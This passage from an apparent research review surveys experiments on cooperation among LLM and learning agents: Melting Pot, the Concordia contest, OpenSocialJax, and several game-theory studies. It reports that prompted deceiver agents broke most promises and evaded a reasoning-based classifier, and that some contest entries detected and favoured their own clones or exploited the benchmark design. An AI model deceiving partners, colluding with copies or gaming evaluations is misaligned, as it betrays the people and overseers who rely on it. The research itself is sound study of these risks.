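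Repetition can help agents coordinate. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) notes that people who play the game repeatedly often take turns, but the models it tested coordinated poorly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking the model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own significantly improved coordination. Coordination also varied between models in the repeated games in *FAIRGAME* (2025), where Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), LLM agents generally reached an equilibrium by the last ten or so of 200 rounds, even when they had to learn the payoffs. However, the prompt had described a cooperative path for them to follow, and two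 rival developers would first have to agree on such a path.

Communication does not always help agents coordinate. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that messages consistently helped in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Bach or Stravinsky, where Llama 4 Maverick coordinated slightly less well when messages were allowed. The study used few runs, but agents that disagree about the best outcome can use messages to press their own case as well as to reach agreement.

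Models also differ in how they divide goods and money. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) gave several models problems in which one division gave everyone equal value, left no one envious, and produced the highest total value. GPT-4o often found that division, but the other models rarely did. Gemini 1.5 Pro often avoided envy by throwing away some of the money. These models are now old, but the result shows that developers can produce agents with different ideas of fairness without choosing a welfare function.

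Obvious cues can settle some conflicts. Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss models with recorded human choices in a game where two players divide disks on a board without communicating. If they agree on who gets a disk, that player receives its value, and otherwise both lose a fifth of it. The larger model did about as well as a simple cooperative strategy that gives each disk to the nearer player. It earned 28.5 on average and the people earned 32.0. The smaller model earned the same but left the people with only 18.8. A cue such as distance helps only if both sides accept it, and a player who would lose by it has a reason to propose another.

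The size of the conflict also affects how agents behave. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents whose valuations differed only slightly behaved symmetrically, and one of them held back from its selfish best response. As the difference grew, they switched abruptly to selfish play. A test with nearly equal payoffs could therefore be misleading about how the same agents would behave in a more lopsided deal.

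In open negotiation, LLM agents seem more likely to give too much away than to reach deadlock. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that LLM agents accepted most offers, while agents built to maximise their gains often refused. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), LLM buyers and sellers agreed easily, but their deals often left joint gains unclaimed or divided them unequally. A high rate of agreement is poor evidence that agents have resolved a disagreement about fairness, because one side may have given in.

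## Tests of cooperation with unfamiliar partners

Most cross-play results so far come from agents that one research team trained for one paper, so the partners were only partly unfamiliar. A more demanding test needs co-players that the agent's developer has never seen, and enough different games that an agent cannot succeed in all of them through one habit that happens to work in some.

### Melting Pot

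*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a suite of tests that pair reinforcement learners with unfamiliar partners. Each test, called a scenario, combines a substrate (the environment, with its map, objects and rules) with a background population of trained agents that play in it. Developers can train their agents in the substrate by any method and for as long as they like, but the agents first meet the background population in the test and cannot update their parameters during it. Because the agents have already trained in the environment, a lower score in the test than in training suggests that they have trouble playing with the unfamiliar agents.

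New co-players take much less work to build than new games. The researchers trained these co-players on made-up rewards, such as a reward for cleaning, and sometimes combined several behaviours with a short script. One such player cleans only while others are cleaning. The suite grew from 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios in 2021 to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022).

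The tested agents are the majority in a resident scenario, where a few strangers join them, and the minority in a visitor scenario. Leibo and colleagues explain why both are needed with the example of a maker of self-driving cars, which cannot know whether its cars will be rare on the road or outnumber all others. Another kind of test uses only copies of one agent, which exposes agents that rely on others to do a particular job.

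The score is the tested agents' average reward. It excludes the background players' rewards, but the researchers suggest tracking those separately to see whether the tested agents harm the background players.

One resident scenario uses Clean Up, the game in which apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean the water. Suppose a developer has trained seven agents together, and they score well in training because two have learned to clean while the other five eat. For the test, the program fills four of the seven places by drawing from these agents at random, with replacement. The other three places go to background players that eat apples and never clean. The chance that none of the four drawn agents is a cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or about 26 per cent, and a team without a cleaner gets almost nothing.

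A team that cleans still has to share the harvest with three free-riders. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four team members should clean at the same time, so that apples grow too fast for the free-riders to eat them all before the cleaners get back to the orchard. The score is the average number of apples per team member. If the four end up with 40, 35, 25 and 20 apples, the score is 30, however many the free-riders took.

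Other scenarios in the same substrate call for different behaviour. In one, three tested agents visit four players that clean almost all the time and hardly eat, so the visitors should eat. In another, the four background players alternate between 200 steps of eating and 200 steps of cleaning, starting with eating. An agent that retaliates permanently against defection would treat the first 200 steps as defection and miss the chance to take turns.

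### What the first results showed

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and in a version that trained on the group's average reward. The shared-reward agents did worse overall. In the stag hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky, two of the three shared-reward versions matched their selfish counterparts in training but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only shared-reward agents did significantly better than random, so neither version was best in every game.

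The 2022 results followed the same broad pattern, although the shared-reward agents now also did best in the stag hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The ranking of the algorithms changed more, with an actor-critic method, a standard kind of policy-gradient learner, moving from last place to first. Agapiou and colleagues think the most likely reason is a component that rescales rewards, which only the winning algorithm had used in 2021. The one algorithm designed for multi-agent play came last, so reward rescaling seems to have mattered more than a design meant for social situations.

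Raw rewards differ from game to game, so the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", a selfish learner that trains directly on the test scenario. The rescaled scores can mislead if either of these agents does unusually well or badly. In the free-rider scenario above, selfish learners do not learn to clean, so the exploiters did no better than random agents, and the other agents' scores look too high.

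In the Coin Game, by contrast, random play does so badly that any sensible agent looks good beside it. If random play earned −90 and the best agent +10, agents that grabbed every coin and finished at 0 would get a normalized score of 0.9. Agapiou and colleagues looked at how their agents played and found that none had learned to cooperate, despite the high scores.

### The 2023 contest

Twenty-three teams entered a 2023 contest built on Melting Pot. In the final phase, each team could submit up to three entries, which the organisers tested on 51 held-out scenarios. Most entries played 80 episodes of each scenario, but eight weaker ones played 20. The average entry scored about 1.2 on a scale where 1 is the score of the best baseline from *Melting Pot 2.0*.

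*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of this success came from cooperation. The organisers had labelled each scenario with its social demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. The reanalysis kept seven of the 16 labels, dropping duplicates and any label that was not associated with lower scores. It then estimated eight numbers between 0 and 1 for each entry: an ability θ for each of the seven demands, and a "base chance" ρ for how well the entry copes when a demand is absent. The expected score in a scenario is the product of seven factors, one for each demand, where the factor is that demand's θ if the scenario makes the demand and ρ if it does not.

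Two invented entries show how this separates social ability from general success. Entry A has ρ = 0.98 and every θ equal to 0.6, and entry B has ρ = 0.93 and every θ equal to 0.8.

| Demands in the scenario | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| One | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Two | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Entry B is better at everything social, but it will lose a contest in which enough of the scenarios make no social demand.

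The real contest looked somewhat like this. The higher-scoring entries had significantly higher base chances, and some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The organisers had also reported that the winner's policy was hand-written for particular substrates, not trained. This was possible because entrants knew the environments in advance and only the co-players were new. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that several leading entries, including some that learned their policies, gained much of their edge in situations where cooperation brought no advantage.

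The evidence for this is only suggestive. Some of the demands appear in only a few scenarios, and several entries have no profile because the model predicted them too poorly. A high base chance may also reflect competence, such as finding apples quickly, rather than an attempt to exploit the contest. Either way, a team could win without having the best cooperator.

### The Concordia contest

A contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 applied the same approach to LLM agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, December 2025) reports the results. In Concordia, agents describe their intended actions in words, and a program called the game master uses a language model to work out what happens next. The contest kept the resident and visitor scenarios but hid more from the entrants. They knew the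 five kinds of setting, but the test changed the time and place, the number of players and the co-players.

| Setting | What the agents do | Where their interests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then play a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or a stag hunt | Each can gain by breaking an agreement |
| Pub Coordination | Choose a pub to meet friends in, though some pubs close without warning | Friends prefer different pubs |
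| Haggling | Bargain over fruit in groups of two to four merchants | Buyers and sellers want different prices |
| Labor Collective Action | Decide each day whether to strike or work | A strike can raise everyone's pay, but strikers lose wages |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages that raiders threaten | Each elder must also satisfy villagers at home |

Every entry ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Contestants supplied the code around it, which determined what the agent remembered, how it prompted the model before acting and what it calculated without the model. The organisers also limited the number of calls to the model. These rules kept teams with more money from buying an advantage, but sharing a model made the agents less unfamiliar to one another, since even entries with very different instructions relied on the same training.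 The contest therefore measured cooperation between separately designed agents that shared a model. Cooperation could well be harder for agents built on different companies' models.

There were 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The organisers tested these agents on 14 held-out scenarios and ranked them by Elo, the chess rating system that gives each player a single number based on wins and losses. The top five agents then played one another and a baseline called the rational agent in a final round of cross-play.

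| Agent | Elo in the first phase | Elo in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| Super agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| Cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| Loss aversion agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

MegaMind, the leader of the first phase, came last in the final round. Its designers had given it several "expert" personalities, from which it picked the one best suited to counter its opponents. The winner, Cgcal, looked for common ground with the others while considering its own expected profit. The rankings are too unstable to show that looking for common ground was the better strategy. On the usual Elo scale, MegaMind's first-phase lead of 24 points over Cgcal means it would win about 53 per cent of their meetings. Other ways of combining the same results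 put Cgcal anywhere from 2nd to 13th in the first phase, and MegaMind 4th of six in the final. The top three in the final are the same under all of these methods.

Scores were low, averaging 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the worst result theoretically possible in each scenario and 1 is the best, although the agents came close to 0.9 in one scenario. Only five entries were significantly better than the baseline. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled the scenarios with the skills they expected them to require. The need for any one of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Smith and colleagues found that the best entries differed from the baseline most in persuasion, while the lowest-scoring entries were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. A cooperative agent needs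 both skills among strangers, because it has to persuade those who hesitate and keep the rest from gaining by free-riding.

Some of the weakness came from the model, Gemma 2 9B, which was small even in 2024 and sometimes failed to produce a meaningful reply. Several teams also reported much higher scores in the development phase than in the final test, so they may have fitted their agents too closely to the practice scenarios.

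Two entries took advantage of the resident scenarios, where most of the players are copies of the tested agent. One tried to detect its clones and cooperate with them, and the other changed strategy when it found likely colluders. They placed only 20th and 23rd by Elo. But an agent that was better at this could earn a good resident score by cooperating with its own copies, like the greeting policy that cooperates only with its own kind. Only the visitor scenarios and the final round would show that it treats strangers differently.

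### OpenSocialJax

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) tests current language models in games whose rules change, which makes a hard-coded policy of little use. The agents have to discover some of the rules while they play. OpenCleanup is a version of Clean Up in which cleaning requires tools. An agent makes a tool by picking up two parts in a certain order, and only seven of the 16 possible sequences produce a working tool. In OpenHarvest, an apple's colour and ripeness determine its value and how fast it grows back. Each game has more than 57 million possible sets of hidden rules, and each set stays in force for five trials of up to 400 steps. The agents keep notes from one trial to the next but cannot talk to each other.

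The main test measured self-play, with five copies of one model playing together. Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most in both games. In OpenHarvest it averaged 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the other six models. Knowledge of the rules does not explain the gap in points, since by the end GPT-6-Sol knew 78 per cent of the apples' values and Claude Opus 5.5 knew 76 per cent. However, Claude ate 72 per cent of its apples at their most valuable stage, compared with 52 per cent for GPT-6-Sol.

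No team kept the orchard alive for a full trial. The Claude team came closest, in its second trial, and then did worse. From the third trial on, almost all its agents, which were copies of the same model, wrote in their notes that holding back was not worthwhile because the others would strip the trees anyway.

Guo and colleagues then tested cross-play between developers by putting Claude Opus 5.5 in a group with Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-6-Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. In OpenCleanup, Claude kept cleaning even after noting that one of the others never did. The group collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own, but Claude earned far less than it had among its copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow. Its return fell to the level of the other models, and the orchard died as early as it did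 in those models' own teams.

The payoffs may explain why Claude kept cooperating in OpenCleanup but gave up in OpenHarvest. To measure them, the researchers filled the groups with copies of GPT-6-Luna, told some to care about the whole group and the rest to care only about themselves, and varied how many received each instruction. In OpenHarvest, the selfish agents earned more however many of the others cooperated. In OpenCleanup, a lone cooperator among four selfish agents earned more than each agent did when all five were selfish, because without a cleaner there is nothing to eat. OpenCleanup is therefore closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma, since each agent would prefer that another clean but is better off cleaning than if nobody does. Claude's cleaning may have been the best response to partners that had stopped, so it is weak evidence of a wish to help them.

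The mixed test used one group of five models and three sets of rules, so the detailed results may not hold for other combinations. All the models also received the same instructions and record-keeping software, which agents from separate developers would not share.

### Three yardsticks

The average payoff in cross-play is the simplest way to compare agents, and Melting Pot's score is a version of it. It takes the mix of co-players as given. In practice, users may drop agents that earn little and adopt those that earn more, which changes the mix. Replicator dynamics is a model of this process. If agents of type i make up a share xᵢ of the population and earn fᵢ on average against the current mix, and the average over the whole population is F, then in the next generation their share is

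xᵢ × fᵢ / F.

Types that earn more than F become more common, and types that earn less become rarer. The second measure is what each agent earns after many generations.

This example compares three agents in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used throughout. One plays tit-for-tat, one always defects, and the third, a random cooperator, cooperates with probability 0.9 in every round, whatever its co-player does. The table gives the expected payoff per round for the agent in each row.

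| | Tit-for-tat | Defector | Random cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 0.90 | 1.89 |
| Defector | 1.20 | 1.00 | 2.80 |
| Random cooperator | 1.92 | 0.10 | 1.90 |

The table gives the benchmarks for equal starting shares. The first and third columns average over all three co-players, including a copy of the agent. Tit-for-tat scores 0.90 against the defector because it earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine.

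| | Average payoff | Payoff after 20 generations | Share of cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1.60 | 1.99 | 67% |
| Defector | 1.67 | 1.27 | 0% |
| Random cooperator | 1.31 | 1.91 | 90% |

Each measure produces a different winner. The defector has the highest average only because it earns 2.80 against the random cooperator. Its share of the population grows from 33 to 41 per cent in four generations, but the random cooperators become rarer, and soon there are too few left to exploit. Tit-for-tat does well against other tit-for-tat players, so it gains as it spreads. It makes up 72 per cent of the population after ten generations and 95 per cent after twenty, when the defector is down to half a per cent.

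A weakness of the second yardstick is that its result can depend on the starting mix of agents. Suppose only tit-for-tat and the defector are present, and tit-for-tat has a share r. Tit-for-tat earns 2r + 0.9(1 − r), while the defector earns 1.2r + (1 − r), so tit-for-tat is ahead only if r is greater than 1/9. Below that, the defector takes over, so whoever sets the starting shares can determine the winner. The model also leaves out new agents that someone might design to exploit the survivors. A developer about to release an agent into today's market may learn more from the plain average, if the test population resembles that market.

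Resident scenarios come close to testing whether a population could resist a takeover, and Smith and colleagues cite evolutionary game theory as their inspiration. But a full test has to compare the residents' payoff with the visitors' payoff. In the Clean Up example, four cleaners averaged 30 apples. If the free-riders took 60 each, users would have good reason to switch to free-riding agents, and the cleaners' score alone would not show this.

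The share of cooperative acts can be calculated without payoffs, and in one-shot games like those in CoopEval it is at least clear which move is cooperative. However, under this measure, cooperating with a defector that will never reciprocate counts in the random cooperator's favour. In larger games it is also hard to say which acts should count as cooperative. In the Melting Pot scenario with four devoted cleaners, for example, an agent that also cleans is wasting its time because the others are already cleaning enough.

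Guo and colleagues measured how widely teams in OpenCleanup shared the work by the effective number of cleaners, 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the team's cleaning. It is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if a single agent does everything. The number fell over the trials for nearly every model, which could mean either that free-riding had spread or that the agents had sensibly divided the labour. To tell these apart, the researchers looked at how much waste each team cleared in total. The teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B cleared about as much as before and earned as much or more, so they had probably specialised. The teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleared noticeably less and earned less.

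## How language-model agents differ from agents trained from scratch

Researchers developed most of the theory of reciprocity and opponent shaping using agents that started from random parameters. LLM agents differ in ways that affect cooperation with unfamiliar agents. They already have behavioural tendencies in the first round, usually adapt without changing their parameters, and can talk to their co-players. Their behaviour also depends on the wording of the prompt, and agents from rival developers may have learned from much of the same text.

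### The starting policy

Naive learners that start from random parameters usually drift into defection, whereas an LLM agent may cooperate from the start. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. In the cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in at least 99 per cent of first rounds, while GPT-5 Nano stayed below 3 per cent in every round. Over whole games, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in coordination games, where scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85.

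A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did, but one developer's models could differ greatly between generations. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. An owner who upgrades an agent's model may therefore change its starting policy unintentionally. Comparisons between large and small models are less reliable because the nine frontier models, which included Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only against fixed strategies, once per combination, whereas the other 16 models also played one another.

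A language model's cooperativeness may begin before the training that makes it a helpful assistant. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) cites a finding by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos that Llama-3-8B already had a cooperative tendency before that training, and that the training weakened it. This finding comes from one pair of models in one game, and the large differences between developers' models suggest that later training matters too.

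Language models can follow habits learned from text even when the payoffs favour a different choice. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested whether twelve open-weight models would adjust to changed payoffs in the ultimatum game. Refusing a split of the 100 points normally leaves both players with nothing, but in the altered version it gave the responder 40. Only a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the one model trained to reason, refused nearly all offers below 40 and accepted those of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which fits the usual human threshold of about a third better than it fits the new payoffs. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points.

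Downes and colleagues saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Groups of four agents drew supplies from a common store. In one condition, each agent had to average at least 13.75 units per period to stay solvent for eight periods. Thirteen of the 60 Claude agents took too little and went bankrupt, although the program granted every request in full and no agent's withdrawals affected anyone else. Some restraint was reasonable because the prompt described a shared resource, but a learner rewarded for staying solvent would probably have found by trial and error that it could take more.

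The setting came from GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, in which LLM agents harvest a resource that grows back. According to *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), smaller models in GovSim consistently used up the resource despite good intentions. The problem persists in more capable models, as the dying orchards in OpenHarvest showed.

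Few studies directly compare language models with a learner that has no knowledge of text. Bin Tareaf compared twelve language models with a simple learner that repeats moves that have scored well, using a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The learner cooperated in 42 per cent of rounds, probably because ten rounds are too few to move it far from random play. Ten of the language models cooperated in at least 73 per cent of rounds, and the other two in at most 7 per cent. None were in the 20 to 50 per cent range typical of people.

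### Adapting within a game

A reinforcement learner needs many games to change its policy, while an LLM agent can change its behaviour after a single observation. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Elif Akata and colleagues ran 1,224 ten-round games between GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older GPT models. Each model's score was its own payoff as a share of the highest it could have earned. GPT-4 scored highest in games of the Prisoner's Dilemma family, at 0.87, but a high score in those games doesn't necessarily mean that the model cooperated.

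In one experiment, GPT-4 played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma that paid 8 points each for mutual cooperation, 5 each for mutual defection, and 10 to a lone defector, leaving the other player with 0. Two copies of GPT-4 cooperated in every round. Against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected for the rest of the game. It earned 90 points and the program earned 10. Had GPT-4 forgiven the program at once, it would have earned 72 and the program 82. Continuing to defect was therefore the best response to a partner that never retaliated, though it cut the joint total from 154 to 100. GPT-4 began cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

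Other models of that period seem to have been more lenient. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025), in *Nicer than Humans*, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents that defected at various rates. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, all three cooperated at least as much as a typical person. Average cooperation is only an indirect measure of forgiveness, however. Affonso measured it more directly, by how often a model cooperated after its co-player had cooperated or defected:

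| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

In a long Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used in earlier sections, a naive learner gains by cooperating only if the gap between these two rates exceeds 50 percentage points. As a rough guide, a naive learner would learn to cooperate if it trained against any of the first three models, and to defect if it trained against either of the last two. This prediction needs testing because the rates pool several games with different payoffs.

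An LLM agent can predict its partner's behaviour without acting on that prediction. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play Bach or Stravinsky (which they call Battle of the Sexes) with a partner that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so the two matched in only half the rounds. When asked to predict the partner's moves, it did so correctly from round 5 onwards, but it started taking turns only when the prompt had it make a prediction before each move. In an experiment with 195 people, the same prompt improved coordination with human partners.

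Newer models respond strongly to how their partner plays. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) paired Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 with scripted partners for 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models cooperated in 91 per cent of rounds with a generous partner and 18 per cent with an extortionate one. By contrast, the gradual learner that Press and Dyson simulated ended up cooperating fully with its extortioner. Because the scripted extortioner's strategy was fixed, the models could not get better terms by refusing to cooperate and only lost points.

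An LLM agent can also reason about the end of a game it has never played, because the prompt may state the number of rounds. In the last round with a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated, while Gemini 3's choice depended partly on the partner's reputation. Affonso found that cooperation by Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro fell to zero in the tenth and last round, while Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time. De Melo and colleagues point out that a co-player could time its defection accordingly if it knew which model it was facing.

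An LLM agent loses what it learns in context when the context ends, unless its software saves notes. Developers can make such learning permanent by fine-tuning the model on game rewards, which lets it adapt both in context and through changes to its weights. An LLM agent may also cooperate steadily without adapting at all, a possibility that *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examines in a group game.

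### Messages in ordinary language

Agents trained from scratch have to invent a code to communicate, and partners from another training run may misread it, as happened in Hanabi. LLM agents can state what they intend, but they have difficulty deciding whether to believe each other.

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tested copies of Gemma 3 12B in 30-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. The program reversed one move in ten at random, so a player could not tell whether a defection was deliberate. They prompted some agents to maximise their own payoff, others to avoid taking advantage of anyone, and others to deceive. After mutual defection, the payoff-maximising agents returned to cooperation 9 per cent of the time without messages and 22 per cent with them. A message could explain that a defection was an accident or propose a fresh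 start.

Messages were useful because most agents kept their word. The payoff-maximisers broke about 1 per cent of their promises to cooperate, the benevolent agents broke none, and the deceivers broke 84 per cent. Deception was not profitable in the two-player game, since a victim could stop cooperating with the deceiver. It was highly profitable in a four-player public goods game, where a victim could not withdraw cooperation from just one player. A lone deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while its partners' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38.

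A classifier given the deceivers' private reasoning did no better than chance at telling which promises were sincere. A classifier given the network's internal activity separated sincere from insincere promises perfectly, although only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere.

### Sensitivity to wording

A reinforcement learner usually receives its observations in a fixed format, whereas an LLM agent receives a written prompt, and changes to the prompt that carry no information about the game can alter the agent's behaviour. When Bin Tareaf listed the two actions in the opposite order, cooperation by Qwen3-14B fell from 85 to 27 per cent, and cooperation by Llama 3.1 8B fell by 40 percentage points.

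Most cases were not this extreme. Presenting the same information differently, such as by reordering the actions or telling the history as a story, had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing the prompt's content, such as by giving a new persona or a moral framing, had a significant effect in 56 of 111. The content changes included an instruction to reason step by step, which reduced Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points.

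These were small models, with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may be steadier. GPT-4 remained unforgiving when Akata and colleagues changed the labels, the currency and the cover story. The Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) cites a test by Tennant and colleagues in which four frontier models changed a moral judgment in 0 to 22 per cent of cases when the same considerations came in a different order. The test did not involve games, but it suggests that order still matters for some frontier models. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, results in Bach or Stravinsky also varied substantially between Arabic, English and Vietnamese, though there were few runs.

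Arbitrary labels can mislead reinforcement learners too, as in the game of ten levers. But their developer normally sets the labels before training, whereas every company that deploys a language model writes its own prompt. Two agents built on the same model by different companies could therefore differ in whether they cooperate, and a cooperation rate measured with one prompt is weak evidence of how the model behaves in general. Affonso controlled for some of these prompt effects by randomising the labels and the order of the options in every game.

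### Likeness between agents

Reinforcement learners trained from different random seeds may share only their code and rewards, but LLM agents may be copies of one model. Even models from rival developers are trained on many of the same books and websites, and this shared background can substitute for joint training.

Bin Tareaf used a naming game to test coordination among copies of the same model. In each round, the program paired 24 copies at random, and each copy proposed one of ten names, remembering only its last five meetings. Ten of the twelve models formed a common convention in most runs. One possible reason was that every agent saw the names in the same order and favoured the same position. When each agent saw its own shuffled list, seven of the eight models tested still converged every time but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. They were still at least twice as fast as a standard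 simulation of agents with no preferences among the names, so copies of a model evidently favoured the same names.

A shared preference helps when it points to a workable convention, but it can also hide problems in testing, because a population of copies lacks the variety of a real one. Downes and colleagues asked their agents how much they would take from a common store for each amount that the others might take. At least 92 per cent of the agents from each model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon's Nova Pro) gave the same type of answer, and none planned to free-ride. About 30 per cent of people do so in a comparable exercise. The absence of free-riders proves little by itself, because the store offered nothing to free-ride on. But with answers this uniform, an agent tested among copies may never meet a different kind of partner.

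An agent could also cooperate with a similar agent because it expects that agent to make the same choice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests whether signals of similarity lead agents to cooperate.

### Human-like groups without human-like individuals

Because language models learn from human text, researchers have hoped to use them in place of people in experiments. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce human behaviour at the population level. Cooperation with a particular partner, however, depends on how each agent responds to what that partner does.

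Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared collective and individual behaviour by repeating a large human experiment with language-model agents. Each player on a network makes one choice per round, which applies to all its neighbours. Two neighbours earned 7 each if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 10 and the other earned nothing. Cooperation levels varied widely across nine open-weight models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families. The researchers continued with a version of Llama 4 because its average cooperation level was closest to the human average, so the match in averages is partly a result of that choice.

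On a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, cooperation among the Llama agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. On average, the agents cooperated 29 per cent of the time and people 37 per cent. Cooperation rates varied much less between individual agents than between individual people, with standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.17. After defecting, the agents on the grid responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some of the statistics closer to the human data, but the decision rules still did not match.

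Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found a similar mismatch in how groups enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and could join either an ordinary group or one whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in the experiment the game was based on. But the Llama agents punished only 0.06 times for every reward they gave, compared with 1.66 times for people.

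Punishment can reduce cooperation among LLM agents. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, the option to punish lowered final contributions for four of the nine models with usable data, whereas it raised them in the human experiment. Contributions fell furthest for the models that spent the most on punishment.

### Reasoning and cooperation

Several studies have found that models trained to reason before answering cooperate less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models in one-shot games, with both models in each pair from the same developer. The Prisoner's Dilemma used the payoffs from the table at the start of this report, multiplied by 100. In the public goods game, four players could each contribute 100 points or keep them, and the pot was doubled and split equally. The table below gives the number of cooperative choices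 in 100 trials.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The o1 model also gave up points to punish someone who had taken points from a third player in only 59 trials, compared with 98 for GPT-4o. When the public goods game lasted ten rounds, groups of four o1 agents cooperated about 20 per cent of the time and earned less than a fifth of what groups of GPT-4o agents earned.

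Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found a similar contrast. The four models without special training in reasoning (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens. The reasoning models contributed less, from 5.4 tokens for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, giving 9.3 tokens at the lowest setting, 11.1 at the next and 12.6 at the highest. The 12.6 figure comes from a single run, but the trend does not suggest that longer reasoning in itself makes a model contribute less.

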